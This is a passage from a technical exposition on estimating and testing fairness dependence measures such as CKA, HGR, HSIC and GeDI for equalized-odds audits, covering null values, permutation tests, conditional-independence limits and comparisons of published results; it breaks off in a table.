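With linear kernels and single numbers, CKA equals r², so its null value is about 1/n regardless of the selection rate and group sizes. For two binary variables, HGR is the absolute value of r. If the variables are independent, r√n approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The average absolute value of that distribution is √(2/π), so the null value of HGR is about 0.8/√n. For the class's actual 200 records, the null values are 0.005 for CKA and 0.056 for HGR, well below the scores of 0.048 and 0.218.

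### More bins raise the null value

Suppose now that Ŷ and S each have ten bins, so each has nine independent features once we remove the constant. Whitening the features of each variable gives 9 × 9 = 81 correlations between Ŷ and S, and the χ² divergence is the sum of their squares. Each square averages 1/(n − 1) under independence, so with 200 records the mean χ² is 81/199 ≈ 0.41. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove the general rule in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a paper on similarity between neural networks. For d₁ and d₂ independent whitened features, the squared covariances add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average.

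HGR is the largest singular value of that 9-by-9 table of correlations. If the entries were independent normal variables with standard deviation 1/√n, the average HGR would be at most (√9 + √9)/√n, or 0.42 for 200 records. The typical value is a little lower, about 0.37. A perfectly fair predictor can therefore get an HGR of nearly 0.4 from an ordinary sample of 200 records.

| Null value | n = 200 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
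|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, yes/no decision, two groups | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| HGR, yes/no decision, two groups | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| HGR, yes/no decision, ten age bands | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| χ², ten bins for each variable | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| HGR, ten bins for each variable | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

With 200 records, replacing two groups with ten age bands is enough to give a fair predictor an HGR of 0.21, almost the same as the running example's 0.218.

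For any kernels, averaging over all shuffles of S gives an exact formula:

null value of CKA = tr(K_c) · tr(L_c) / ((n − 1) · ‖K_c‖ · ‖L_c‖).

An auditor can compute this from the centred Gram matrices without shuffling. The ratio tr(K_c)/‖K_c‖ is 1 when the kernel has a single feature, and it grows as the variance spreads over more features. In the earlier example, with 200 different scores, a very narrow Gaussian kernel and a binary S, the formula gives 0.07, fourteen times the value for a yes/no decision.

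Ordinary rate gaps have the same problem when there are many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of group differences, including those in open-source fairness tools, exaggerate them because they ignore sampling error. A set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), corrects the variance of the group rates by subtracting their average squared standard error and replacing a negative result with zero. According to the slides, different groupings of the same people can also carry different amounts of bias, which makes them hard to compare.

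### Rare labels and small groups

The null value of CKA doesn't depend on the group sizes, but the signal does. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p in a class of n records, the variance of the observed gap under independence is

q(1 − q) / (n · p(1 − p)),

where q is the overall selection rate. What counts is therefore n · p(1 − p), which is close to the size of the smaller group when that group is rare. Take 10,000 records of which 5% have Y = 1, and suppose 5% of those positives belong to the smaller group. That leaves 25 people. With q = 0.7, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.094 by chance, so a real gap of 0.2 is only about two standard deviations from zero.

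The table shows how many records an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 around a selection rate of 0.7, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of smaller group in the class | Records in the label class | Total records if the class is 50% of the data | Total records if the class is 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 165 | 330 | 3,300 |
| 15% | 320 | 650 | 6,500 |
| 5% | 870 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

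Halving the gap quadruples every number in the table. The middle row is realistic. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn report that women make up 33% of the Adult training records but 15% of the high earners, so conditioning on high income more than halves the share of women, the group an audit for sex discrimination most needs.

### Correcting the bias

The unbiased estimator HSIC_u averages exactly zero over the random assignments of the 20 records. For the 20-record version of the running example it is −0.0003, which correctly indicates that the sample contains no evidence of a violation.

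The unbiased estimate is still noisy. With 20 records, it is negative in 86% of the random assignments and clearly positive in the other 14%. An auditor who sees a single value of 0.0085 can't tell from that value alone whether the predictor is fair.

Debiased CKA replaces all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula with unbiased estimates. It is −0.005 for the 20 records and 0.043 for the 200, while ordinary CKA is 0.048 for both. *MIRCID* (2026), which uses the formula in drug research, points out that negative values are normal. They don't mean that the variables are independent. The ratio is undefined if the predictor selects only one person in a label class, because the unbiased HSIC of Ŷ with itself is then exactly 0.

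Debiased CKA is still slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, and no cleverer formula can fix this. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. They study neural recordings, in which both the inputs and the neurons are samples, but the argument carries over to an audit. Let two equal groups have Y = 1, and let the predictor select nobody from group b and a share t of group a. Then

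HSIC = t²/16 and CKA = t/(2 − t).

The probability of any particular sample of n records is a polynomial in t, so the expected value of any estimator is too. HSIC is a polynomial in t and has an unbiased estimator, but CKA is not a polynomial in t, so no estimator of it is unbiased for every t.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) identifies another bias in the denominator of debiased CKA, which arises when the features are themselves a random sample. This bias affects random Fourier features but not an exact kernel, whose features are fixed. An auditor who uses random Fourier features to save time should check that the score stays stable as their number increases.

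### Shuffling S within label classes

A permutation test compares the score with the scores of shuffled data instead of correcting its average.

1. Compute the score on the real data.
2. Shuffle the values of S among the records of each label class, leaving Ŷ and Y in place, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this K times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

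If equalized odds holds, every arrangement of S within a class is equally likely, so the real score is no more likely to be extreme than the scores computed after shuffling S within classes. The false alarm rate is therefore at most the chosen level, for any sample size and any kernel. Shuffling S across the whole dataset would be a mistake because it would also erase the relationship between S and Y, which equalized odds allows.

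With 20 records in the class Y = 1, about 63% of shuffles produce a gap of at least 0.2 (a p-value of about 0.63), so the test can't detect the violation. With the full 200 records, only about 0.3% of shuffles produce a gap that large, and the test detects the same violation easily.

In step 2, the auditor has to repeat every calculation that produced the final score, including any maximum over classes. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of M null scores grows with √(log M). Suppose a fair predictor has ten label classes of 20 records each. The null value of HGR is about 0.18 in a single class, but the highest of the ten is typically about 0.42. Comparing 0.42 with the null value for one class would suggest serious unfairness where there is none, so the auditor should compare it with the highest score from each shuffle.

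Gröger and colleagues also turn the test into a score. They find the threshold that only 5% of shuffles (or another chosen share) exceed, set values below it to zero, and rescale the rest so that the maximum stays at 1. With a linear rescaling, the running example's CKA of 0.048 becomes about 0.03.

If a label class has ten records and one belongs to the smaller group, the group labels can be arranged in only ten distinct ways, so the p-value for that class can't fall much below 0.1, however extreme the prediction. With a million records, a gap of half a percentage point can be highly significant, so a small p-value doesn't mean the violation is large.

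### Intervals and convergence rates

A confidence interval shows how large the violation might be. For the running example's 200 positives, the gap of 0.2 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.063. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.08 to 0.32, which corresponds to 0.08 to 0.35 for HGR and 0.007 to 0.125 for CKA. The largest plausible CKA is about 18 times the smallest, even though the violation is statistically clear.

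For scores without a simple standard error, the usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws records with replacement from each label class and recomputes the score. Xiong and colleagues recommend it for their kernel distance, except when the true value is at or near zero, where the bootstrap is unreliable and a permutation test is safer. Resampling also biases a plug-in score upward because it adds its own noise, so the average CKA of the resamples exceeds the CKA of the sample by about another 1/n. Since CKA is never negative, an interval made from the percentiles of the resamples will almost never reach zero, even for a fair predictor. Bootstrapping the signed gap avoids this.

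These methods account for chance variation within one population, but not for differences between populations. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn trained several models on income data from California, each with an equal opportunity gap of 0.02 in training, and tested them on each of the 50 states. The average gap across the states was between 0.035 and 0.135, depending on the training method.

The error of unbiased HSIC shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when there is dependence and 1/n when there is none. In the class Y = 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.0016 for the running example and 0.0004 for a fair predictor with the same overall selection rate. Xiong and colleagues derive a similar rate for HSIC and show that it doesn't depend on the dimension of the data. Adding attributes to S therefore doesn't slow the rate, though it can make the true HSIC smaller and harder to distinguish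 from zero.

Ni and Huo prove an error bound for EO_k², the square of their kernel statistic for equalized odds. The bound holds for all neural-network encoders of a given type at once, so it still applies when training uses the data to pick the encoder. With high probability the error is at most of order √(log d / (n₀ + n₁)), where d is the number of inputs and n₀ and n₁ are the sample sizes of the two groups. The total n₀ + n₁ can make an unbalanced dataset look more informative than it is. If one group has 25 members, the average over that group stays noisy however many records the other group has, so the constant in the bound must grow with the imbalance.

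### The impossibility theorem for continuous labels

Shuffling within label classes requires several records with the same label. If Y is income and no two people earn exactly the same amount, each class has one record, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is always 1. Shuffling within bins of Y instead can make a fair predictor look unfair. In the earlier Gaussian example, a fair predictor had a correlation of 0.191 with S in the outermost of ten bins. With 100 records in such a bin, a test at the 5% level would wrongly flag the predictor about half the time.

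Better methods exist, but none can work for every distribution. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a limit on all tests of conditional independence given a continuous Y. If a test's false alarm rate is at most α for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, then its probability of detecting a violation is also at most α, for every violation and every sample size. At α = 5%, such a test is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

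He et al. illustrate the difficulty with a hidden digit. Y is a normal variable, and D is its thirtieth decimal digit, from 0 to 9. Ŷ and S each equal D plus independent standard normal noise. Equalized odds holds exactly, because Y determines D, and once D is fixed only the independent noise remains. But Ŷ and S have a correlation of 0.89, and neither shows any relationship with Y on a plot, so any practical method would report a large violation.

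Every unfair predictor has a fair twin whose data look the same. Roughly, one can construct the twin by altering each person's label in a remote decimal place so that the new digits encode S. The altered label determines S, so Ŷ is trivially independent of S given the altered label. A test therefore flags the unfair predictor and its twin equally often. Since the false alarm rate for the twin must be at most α, the test can flag the unfair predictor with probability at most α.

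Shah and Peters show that some violations are undetectable even though they differ from every conditionally independent distribution by at least 1/24 in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The theorem therefore cannot be explained only by unfair distributions that lie arbitrarily close to fair ones.

The theorem requires Y to be continuous, but not Ŷ or S. If Y takes two values, the auditor can get a valid test with real power by testing independence within each class and combining the results. With continuous labels, the kernel methods rule out information hidden in the digits of Y by assuming smoothness.

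### False alarms from imperfect regressions

He and colleagues doubt that hidden digits, an extreme construction, explain why these tests so often fail in practice. They attribute the failures to errors in the estimated conditional mean embeddings. They also give a test that would be valid for every distribution if the auditor knew the true embeddings. With kernel values of at most 1, it raises an alarm when the KCI estimate exceeds 32√(log(1/α)/(n − 1)). This test is so cautious that a KCI of 0.00125, the highest value for the running example with linear kernels on Ŷ and S, would cross the threshold only with about 2 billion records.

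In practice the regressions have errors, which can look like unfairness. In the Gaussian example, Ŷ = Y + noise is fair and the average of S at each Y is Y/2. Kernel ridge regression pulls its predictions towards zero. If it estimates both slopes 10% too low, the residual of Ŷ still contains 0.1Y and the residual of S contains 0.05Y. Since Y has variance 2, the residuals have a covariance of 0.1 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.01 and a correlation of 0.014. With 1,000 records this correlation is negligible. With 20,000 it reaches the usual threshold for significance, and a test based on the residual covariance flags the fair predictor half the time. More records make these false alarms more frequent unless the regressions also improve.

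For GCM, Shah and Peters require the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. For KCI, He and colleagues show that if the regression errors stay fixed as n grows, the statistic settles at a positive constant while the threshold falls as 1/n, so false alarms become certain.

One experiment measured how the false alarm rate depends on the number of records used to fit the regressions. It used simulated data in which the averages of Ŷ and S were different smooth functions of Y. The nominal false alarm rate was 0.05, and every test used 200 records held out from the regressions. With 1,000 records for the regressions, the false alarm rate stayed under control at every bandwidth of the weighting kernel on Y. With only 200, it rose sharply over a range of bandwidths.

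This undermines the way He and colleagues choose the bandwidth. To increase power, they maximise the ratio of the KCI estimate to its standard deviation on training data. That ratio is often highest where leftover errors look like dependence, so the procedure tends to pick bandwidths that cause false alarms. The table gives the results of a further simulation, in which Y had several coordinates, at the nominal rate of 0.05.

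| Coordinates of Y that carry the dependence | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones that predict Ŷ and S | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Different ones | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Choosing the kernel on one half of the data and testing on the other half doesn't solve this, since both halves rely on the same flawed regressions. In an unconditional test, the shuffled scores would have the same flaws, so the threshold would adjust, but no such shuffling is available here.

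### SplitKCI and the cost of regression

*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) introduces SplitKCI, a method that reduces these errors. KCI compares the residual features of every pair of records. Both residuals come from the same regression, so its random errors enter twice and their product tends to be positive. SplitKCI fits the regression for one variable, say Ŷ, separately on two halves of the training data, and takes each record's residual in a pair from a different fit. The random errors in the two residuals are then independent and average out.

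Each fit has only half the data, but the error of kernel regression falls so slowly with sample size that halving the data adds less bias than the independence between the fits removes. Splitting the data removes a term with a constant of over 5,000 from the bound on the bias and doubles a much smaller term, though the paper says such constants are unlikely to be tight. Splitting doesn't remove the error common to both fits, such as the 10% shrinkage in the example above. Extra records with only S and Y help reduce this error because they improve the other regression.

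SplitKCI sets its threshold with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies each record's contribution by a random sign. The proof that this works in large samples requires the number of regression records, m, to grow much faster than the number of test records, n. Even under the most favourable smoothness assumptions, m must grow faster than n².

In simulations with 100 test records, SplitKCI raised fewer false alarms than KCI, but on some tasks its false alarm rate reached the nominal 5% only when both regressions had plenty of data. GCM had a 5% false alarm rate on a task where the noise in one variable was the square of the noise in the other, but it almost never detected the violation there because those residuals are uncorrelated. The kernel tests usually detected it.

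Pogodin and colleagues also tested SplitKCI on car insurance prices from California, Texas, Missouri and Illinois. Ŷ is the price, S indicates whether the neighbourhood is a minority neighbourhood, and Y is the driver's risk. To create data with no violation, they shuffled prices within 20 clusters of similar risk, and both KCI and SplitKCI kept to the 5% false positive rate. On the real prices, KCI, SplitKCI and GCM all found dependence in all four states.

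The same slow regression limits CIRCE, the training penalty that regresses only the features of S on Y. Pogodin and colleagues show in the CIRCE paper that, at best, its error is of order

1/√B + 1/M^(1/4),

where B is the batch size and M is the number of records in the regression. Halving the regression term takes 16 times as many records. In their image experiment, with B = 1,024 and M = 5,898, the two terms are 0.03 and 0.11 before constants. M would have to be about a million to make them equal.

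### Mini-batches in training

Neural networks train on small batches, so a penalty computed on a batch has the null value of a small sample. Suppose a batch has 256 records and 5% of people have Y = 1. The batch then has about 13 records with Y = 1, and the null value of CKA for that class is about 0.08, which is larger than the real signal in the running example. If the smaller group makes up 5% of that class, about half of all batches contain no records from that group with Y = 1, and CKA for the class is undefined in those batches.

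Averaging over many batches removes the noise but not the bias. For a fair predictor and linear kernels, the average plug-in HSIC of a batch of B records is about Var(Ŷ) · Var(S)/B. The optimiser can reduce this value by shrinking all predictions towards their mean, which lowers accuracy without making the model fairer. Unbiased HSIC avoids this problem because its average is zero for a fair predictor.

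Ratios such as CKA and χ² are harder to correct. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, solve the problem for χ², which they call exponential Rényi mutual information. Their method, FERMI, relies on an identity that is easiest to see for single numbers. For any a and any positive b,

a²/b = max over w of (2wa − w²b).

If a and b are averages over the data, a batch gives a biased estimate of a²/b. But for a fixed w, the expression in brackets is an average over records, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. FERMI does the same with a matrix W in place of w. At each step it updates W to increase the expression and the model to reduce the expression plus prediction error. The only quantity it needs from the full dataset is each group's share, which it computes once.

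Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges for any batch size, even 1, and that it extends to equalized odds. Their guarantee applies to the χ² of the training set, a plug-in estimate that is above zero on average even when the population's χ² is zero. This estimate approaches the population's χ² only as the training set grows, so FERMI removes the bias from small batches but not the bias from a small dataset.

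Researchers compared FERMI with three other penalties on the Adult dataset, using batches of 1 to 64 records and demographic parity as the target. With batches of one record, none of the other three did better than a baseline that replaces a random share of the predictions with the majority label. FERMI with batches of four came close to its results on the full dataset. Its results were also only slightly worse when the researchers hid the sex of 90% of the people at random, which left about 3,000 records for estimating the penalty.

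## What a score means, and where the measures disagree

A score well above its null value is evidence that Ŷ depends on S within a label class, but HGR does not measure how far the outputs differ. Suppose a credit model outputs 0.5 + 0.001·S for everyone who repaid their loan, where S is age in years, spread evenly from 20 to 60. The outputs range from 0.52 to 0.56, and HGR is 1, its maximum, because age determines the output. A second model that outputs 0.1 + 0.01·S, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7, also has an HGR of 1.

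Whether this is a flaw depends on how the lender uses the score. If the score sets the interest rate, a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old get almost the same rate under the first model. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.54, it approves everyone over 40 and rejects everyone under 40, and an HGR of 1 is a reasonable description.

### Measures that keep the size of the gap

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, criticise HGR for three reasons. First, overfitting drives its sample version to 1. Second, it reacts to differences in the spread of predictions even when the average prediction is the same at every value of S. Third, it doesn't change when all the predictions are compressed, although compressing them may reduce the harm.

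Their alternative is Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI). The user picks some functions of S, such as S and S², and fits the predictions to them by least squares:

Ŷ ≈ α₀ + α₁f₁(S) + … + α_k f_k(S), GeDI = |α₁| + … + |α_k|.

If S is the only function, GeDI is |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), the absolute slope of the regression line. It is 0.001 for the first credit model and 0.01 for the second. For two groups coded 0 and 1, this slope is the gap between their mean predictions, so GeDI is 0.2 in both label classes of the running example. In this case GeDI equals an older index, the sum of the distances between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean. Users can also limit each coefficient separately, for example to allow a straight-line trend with age but no curve.

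With several functions, GeDI adds coefficients with different units, so the total is hard to interpret. For the earlier predictor, which selects 80% of people aged 30 to 50 and 60% of the rest, GeDI is 0 with S alone. With S and S², it is 0.057 if age is in years, 0.63 if age is in decades and 0.0007 if age is in years counted from 40. All three fits give the same curve, so an auditor should publish the curve rather than the total.

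GeDI also depends only on the average prediction. In the example where group a scores 0.5 and group b scores 0.2 or 0.8, GeDI is 0 and HGR is 1. Giuliani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a harmless third variable may explain the difference in spread. It is a defect for equalized odds, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match.

A simpler measure of size is generalized demographic parity (GDP), which other researchers proposed in 2022. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, define it as

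GDP = E_S | E[Ŷ | S] − E[Ŷ] |,

the average distance between the mean prediction at each value of S and the overall mean. They prefer it to HGR partly because they consider accurate estimation of HGR for continuous attributes an unsolved problem, whereas standard kernel smoothing can estimate GDP. Its unit is that of the prediction, and recoding S does not change it. GDP is 0.01 for the first credit model, 0.1 for the second and 0.1 for the predictor that favours people aged 30 to 50. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p it equals 2p(1 − p) times the gap, so it shrinks when one group is small. Like GeDI, it is zero whenever the averages agree. Both measures were designed without conditioning on Y, so an audit of equalized odds has to compute them inside each label class.

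HSIC also depends on the scale of the predictions. With linear kernels, it is 0.018 for the first credit model and 1.8 for the second, a hundredfold difference when the slopes differ tenfold. But HSIC has no natural unit. The first model's 0.018 is about seven times the 0.0025 in the running example, where the gap is 20 percentage points.

### One predictor, several verdicts

The running example has a gap of the same size in both label classes. The measures still disagree about which class is worse.

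| Measure | Y = 1 (rates 0.8, 0.6) | Y = 0 (rates 0.1, 0.3) | Worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates; GeDI | 0.2 | 0.2 | Equal |
| GDP | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| HSIC, linear kernels | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Equal |
| CKA | 0.048 | 0.063 | Y = 0 |
| HGR | 0.218 | 0.25 | Y = 0 |
| Mutual information (natural logarithm) | 0.024 | 0.032 | Y = 0 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 0.120 | 0.088 | Y = 1 |
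| Lower selection rate / higher | 0.75 | 0.33 | Y = 0 |
| Lower rejection rate / higher | 0.5 | 0.78 | Y = 1 |

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is the penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. If p and q are the distributions of outputs in the two groups, it is

−log[ (Σ p(u)q(u))² / (Σ p(u)² · Σ q(u)²) ],

which depends only on the angle between p and q as lists of numbers. (The table uses the exact shares; for continuous scores, the paper replaces each sum with an average of kernel values.) For a given gap, the angle is widest when the rates are near 0.5. HGR is lowest there, because the decisions then vary most. Neither is wrong, and which class is more unfair is not a statistical question.

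HGR is easier to interpret when there are only two groups. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Nouiehed and colleagues, 2019) proves that HGR² is then also the share of the variance in S explained by the best least-squares prediction from Ŷ. In the class Y = 1, the decision explains 4.8% of the variance in group membership. Guessing "a" for everyone selected and "b" for everyone rejected is correct for 120 of 200 people, or 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

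### What to report beside a score

An auditor can prevent most misreadings by publishing the group rates, the number of records behind each rate, the null value, and the kernels or HGR estimator used. The table lists these for the running example.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Records in group a, group b | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Selection rate in a, in b | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| Gap (a − b), with 95% interval | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | −0.20 (−0.31 to −0.09) |
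| HGR, from the 2-by-2 table | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| Null value of HGR | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| CKA, linear kernels | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| Null value of CKA | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| p-value from shuffling S within the class | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The signed gap is the most useful line because it shows which group is better off, which the dependence measures do not. If the auditor combines the classes into one number, the report should name the rule, such as the maximum or the weighted mean.

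For a continuous attribute, a short table or plot of the mean prediction at each value of S replaces the rates. For the first credit model, one could write: "HGR 1; mean score 0.52 at age 20, rising by 0.01 per decade to 0.56 at age 60; GDP 0.01." If the lender applies a threshold, the approval rate by age should also be included. If the label is continuous, the auditor should also state how they conditioned on it, with the bins or the regression settings.

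### Thresholds in law and in research

The best-known legal threshold comes from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection, which Lee and colleagues cite. Under these guidelines, a ratio between two groups' selection rates below four fifths is a sign of adverse impact. The ratio does not condition on Y, so it concerns demographic parity. In the running example the ratio is 1, so the predictor passes.

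The four-fifths rule does not correspond to a fixed HGR value. When two groups are the same size and one has four fifths of the other's selection rate, HGR is 0.23 if the higher rate is 90%, 0.10 if it is 50%, and 0.035 if it is 10%. A limit of 0.1 on HGR would therefore be stricter than the four-fifths rule for a lender that approves most applicants and looser for one that approves few.

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including age, sex and race, but sets no numerical threshold. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, cite this prohibition as a reason to develop methods for continuous attributes.

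Researchers choose their own limits on these scores. Giuliani and Lombardi capped HGR at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the dataset, and Giuliani and colleagues capped GeDI at 20% of its value in the original data. These limits make experiments comparable, but a score below the limit is not a reason to call a model acceptable.

### Rate gaps as a common yardstick

A fair comparison of two methods trained with different measures of dependence needs a third measure. For yes/no decisions and two groups, most papers use the equal opportunity gap, the difference in true positive rates between the groups. Mary and colleagues tested their χ² penalty this way. The table gives accuracy and the gap, both in percentage points, for a neural network with and without the penalty and for an earlier method that trains a support vector machine under a fairness constraint.

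| Dataset | Plain network: accuracy, gap | With χ² penalty: accuracy, gap | Constrained machine: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84, 14 | 83, 3 | 77, 1 |
| German | 74, 47 | 73, 25 | 73, 5 |
| COMPAS | 97, 1 | 96, 0 | 96, 9 |
| Drug | 79, 15 | 78, 0 | 79, 10 |
| Arrhythmia | 74, 19 | 75, 15 | 75, 5 |

On Adult, the penalty removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by one point. On German, a credit dataset, it halved the gap but left 25 points, plus or minus 14, and the constrained machine did far better. Mary and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets are difficult for their method, and attribute this partly to the neural network.

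They scored their models with HGR because continuous attributes don't divide people into groups whose rates can be compared. The task, on Communities and Crime, was to predict the crime rate of a US community. Their penalty sums χ² over the labels, and their score is the largest HGR at any label. Since χ² is an upper bound on HGR², training pushes down an upper bound on the square of that score. The comparison still shows that the penalty works with mini-batches, where one rival penalty did poorly, but it is weaker evidence that the models are fairer by other standards.

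Comparing gaps across papers is riskier than it looks. Three papers report results for a plain neural network on the same named datasets:

| Dataset | Mary and colleagues: accuracy, gap | Liu and colleagues: accuracy, gap | *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84, 14 | 84, 19 | 86, 8 (gender) |
| COMPAS | 97, 1 | 90, 6 | 67, 19 (race) |
| German | 74, 47 | 74, 11 | – |

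An accuracy of 97% in one paper and 67% in another suggests that the networks saw different features or predicted different labels. On the German dataset, one paper reports a gap of 11 points with a standard deviation of 35 over ten runs, so its 11 and the other paper's 47 may both be noisy estimates of the same value. Results for the χ² penalty also differ on Adult, where the paper that introduced it reports a gap of 3 points and Liu and colleagues report 8.

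Liu and colleagues write that a FairCOCCO penalty gave the fairest models on every binary dataset except Drug. But in their table for Adult, FairCOCCO has a gap of 4 points and the constrained support vector machine has a gap of 1, although the support vector machine was two points less accurate.

### Several attributes at once

FairCOCCO is mainly meant to protect several attributes of any type together. Liu and colleagues compared it with the χ² penalty and with a penalty based on mutual information. Neither of these handles a mix of attribute types, so for both methods they used a separate penalty for each attribute. The table shows results for three of their five datasets. The joint score is the FairCOCCO score for all attributes, and the gap is the equal opportunity gap for one attribute, which is split at its median if it is continuous.

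| Dataset (attribute for the gap) | Penalty | Error or accuracy | Joint score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime (share of Black residents) | None | Error 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| | χ² | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| | Mutual information | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | FairCOCCO | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| KDD-Census (age) | None | Accuracy 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| | χ² | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| | Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
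| | FairCOCCO | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Credit Card (sex) | None | Accuracy 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| | χ² | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| | Mutual information | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | FairCOCCO | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The joint score favors FairCOCCO because that model was trained to lower the norm on which the score depends. The gap is better evidence, and on KDD-Census FairCOCCO has a large advantage by that measure too. Its advantage is smaller elsewhere. On Credit Card, the gap by education is 0.02 for all four models, with or without a penalty. On Communities and Crime, FairCOCCO and the mutual information penalty tie at 0.11 for the share of Asian residents, and every penalty nearly tripled the prediction error. However, a gap for one attribute doesn't measure joint protection, for which the paper's only evidence is its own score.

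### When the winner changes with the measure

Lee and colleagues found that Soft-HGR beat the χ² penalty on mutual information but not on HGR. They tested on only 200 communities, few enough for null values to matter. In a second experiment, they trained a network with no penalty, then took five more training steps with a penalty on only ten records. This time Soft-HGR beat χ² on both measures, which suggests that it suits cases where few records include S.

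Störck and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, scoring the same predictions with three measures. HGR and GDP did not condition on Y. The third measure, pairwise fairness, compares predictions for pairs of people, and they used a version that targets equalized odds. The methods they tested included a neural network with the χ² penalty, kernel regression with the HSIC penalty from *Fair Kernel Learning*, and their own method, which removes from the kernel matrix the directions that predict S.

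On Communities and Crime, with strong penalties, the χ² network and the HSIC regression beat the new method on HGR, but the margin was much smaller on the other two measures. With weak penalties, the new method with support vector regression was slightly ahead. On income data from Montana, with age as S, the new method was generally best, most clearly on GDP, and the HSIC regression beat the χ² network even on HGR. On commuting times, most methods predicted no better than a constant, so their fairness scores mean little.

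A further test on the income data compared the method with a version that removes only linear information about age. After enough rounds, the linear version stopped getting fairer while its error kept growing. The gap between the two methods was much larger under HGR and pairwise fairness than under GDP. This is expected from the definitions, because GDP measures only changes in the average prediction.

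Baharlouei and colleagues compared an HGR penalty with HSIC and Pearson penalties in logistic regression, aiming for demographic parity and measuring it by rate ratios and rate gaps. On Adult, Bank and German, the HGR penalty lost less accuracy, and the HSIC and Pearson penalties could not improve fairness beyond a certain level. They attribute this to nonlinear dependence and describe HSIC as a linear measure, which is true only with linear kernels.

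That explanation fits the experiments with several groups, where a linear kernel on a single numeric code can miss differences, but not the two-group experiments on Adult and Bank. The HGR penalty uses the predicted probability as the chance of a positive outcome, so with two groups it is zero exactly when their mean probabilities are equal. The same is true of linear-kernel HSIC on those probabilities. The difference must come from something else, such as the tuning or the output each penalty was applied to.

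The regulariser based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence was also compared with HSIC. Neither penalty conditioned on Y. The table gives the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset, attribute | Plain network | HSIC penalty | Cauchy-Schwarz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 16.5, 8.4 | 2.7, 18.5 | 2.4, 2.3 |
| Adult, race | 13.5, 9.3 | 7.9, 2.1 | 2.2, 0.4 |
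| COMPAS, gender | 13.2, 11.4 | 1.8, 2.6 | 1.3, 0.4 |
| COMPAS, race | 17.2, 19.4 | 2.2, 2.7 | 1.8, 1.5 |
| Census income, gender | 10.3, 2.1 | 1.5, 5.0 | 0.8, 0.9 |

In both gender tasks on income data, the HSIC penalty nearly closed the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. FAIRSPLIT's HSIC baseline had the same problem on Adult. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty lowered both gaps in all five rows, with accuracy similar to that of the HSIC penalty. However, its formula does not target equalized odds, so the equal opportunity gap may not fall on other data.

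### Conditioning mattered more than the choice of measure

In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) trained the same network with three dependence measures, each with and without conditioning on the label. They compared the results by accuracy on an unbiased test set, which favours none of the three measures.

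The task used 600 tiny training images in which every cross was green and every square violet. In the test images, colour and shape were unrelated. In one version the network had to learn the shape and ignore the colour, and in the other it had to do the reverse. The table gives test accuracy averaged over 100 runs.

| Penalty | Learn shape: plain | Learn shape: conditional | Learn colour: plain | Learn colour: conditional |
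|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.583 | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
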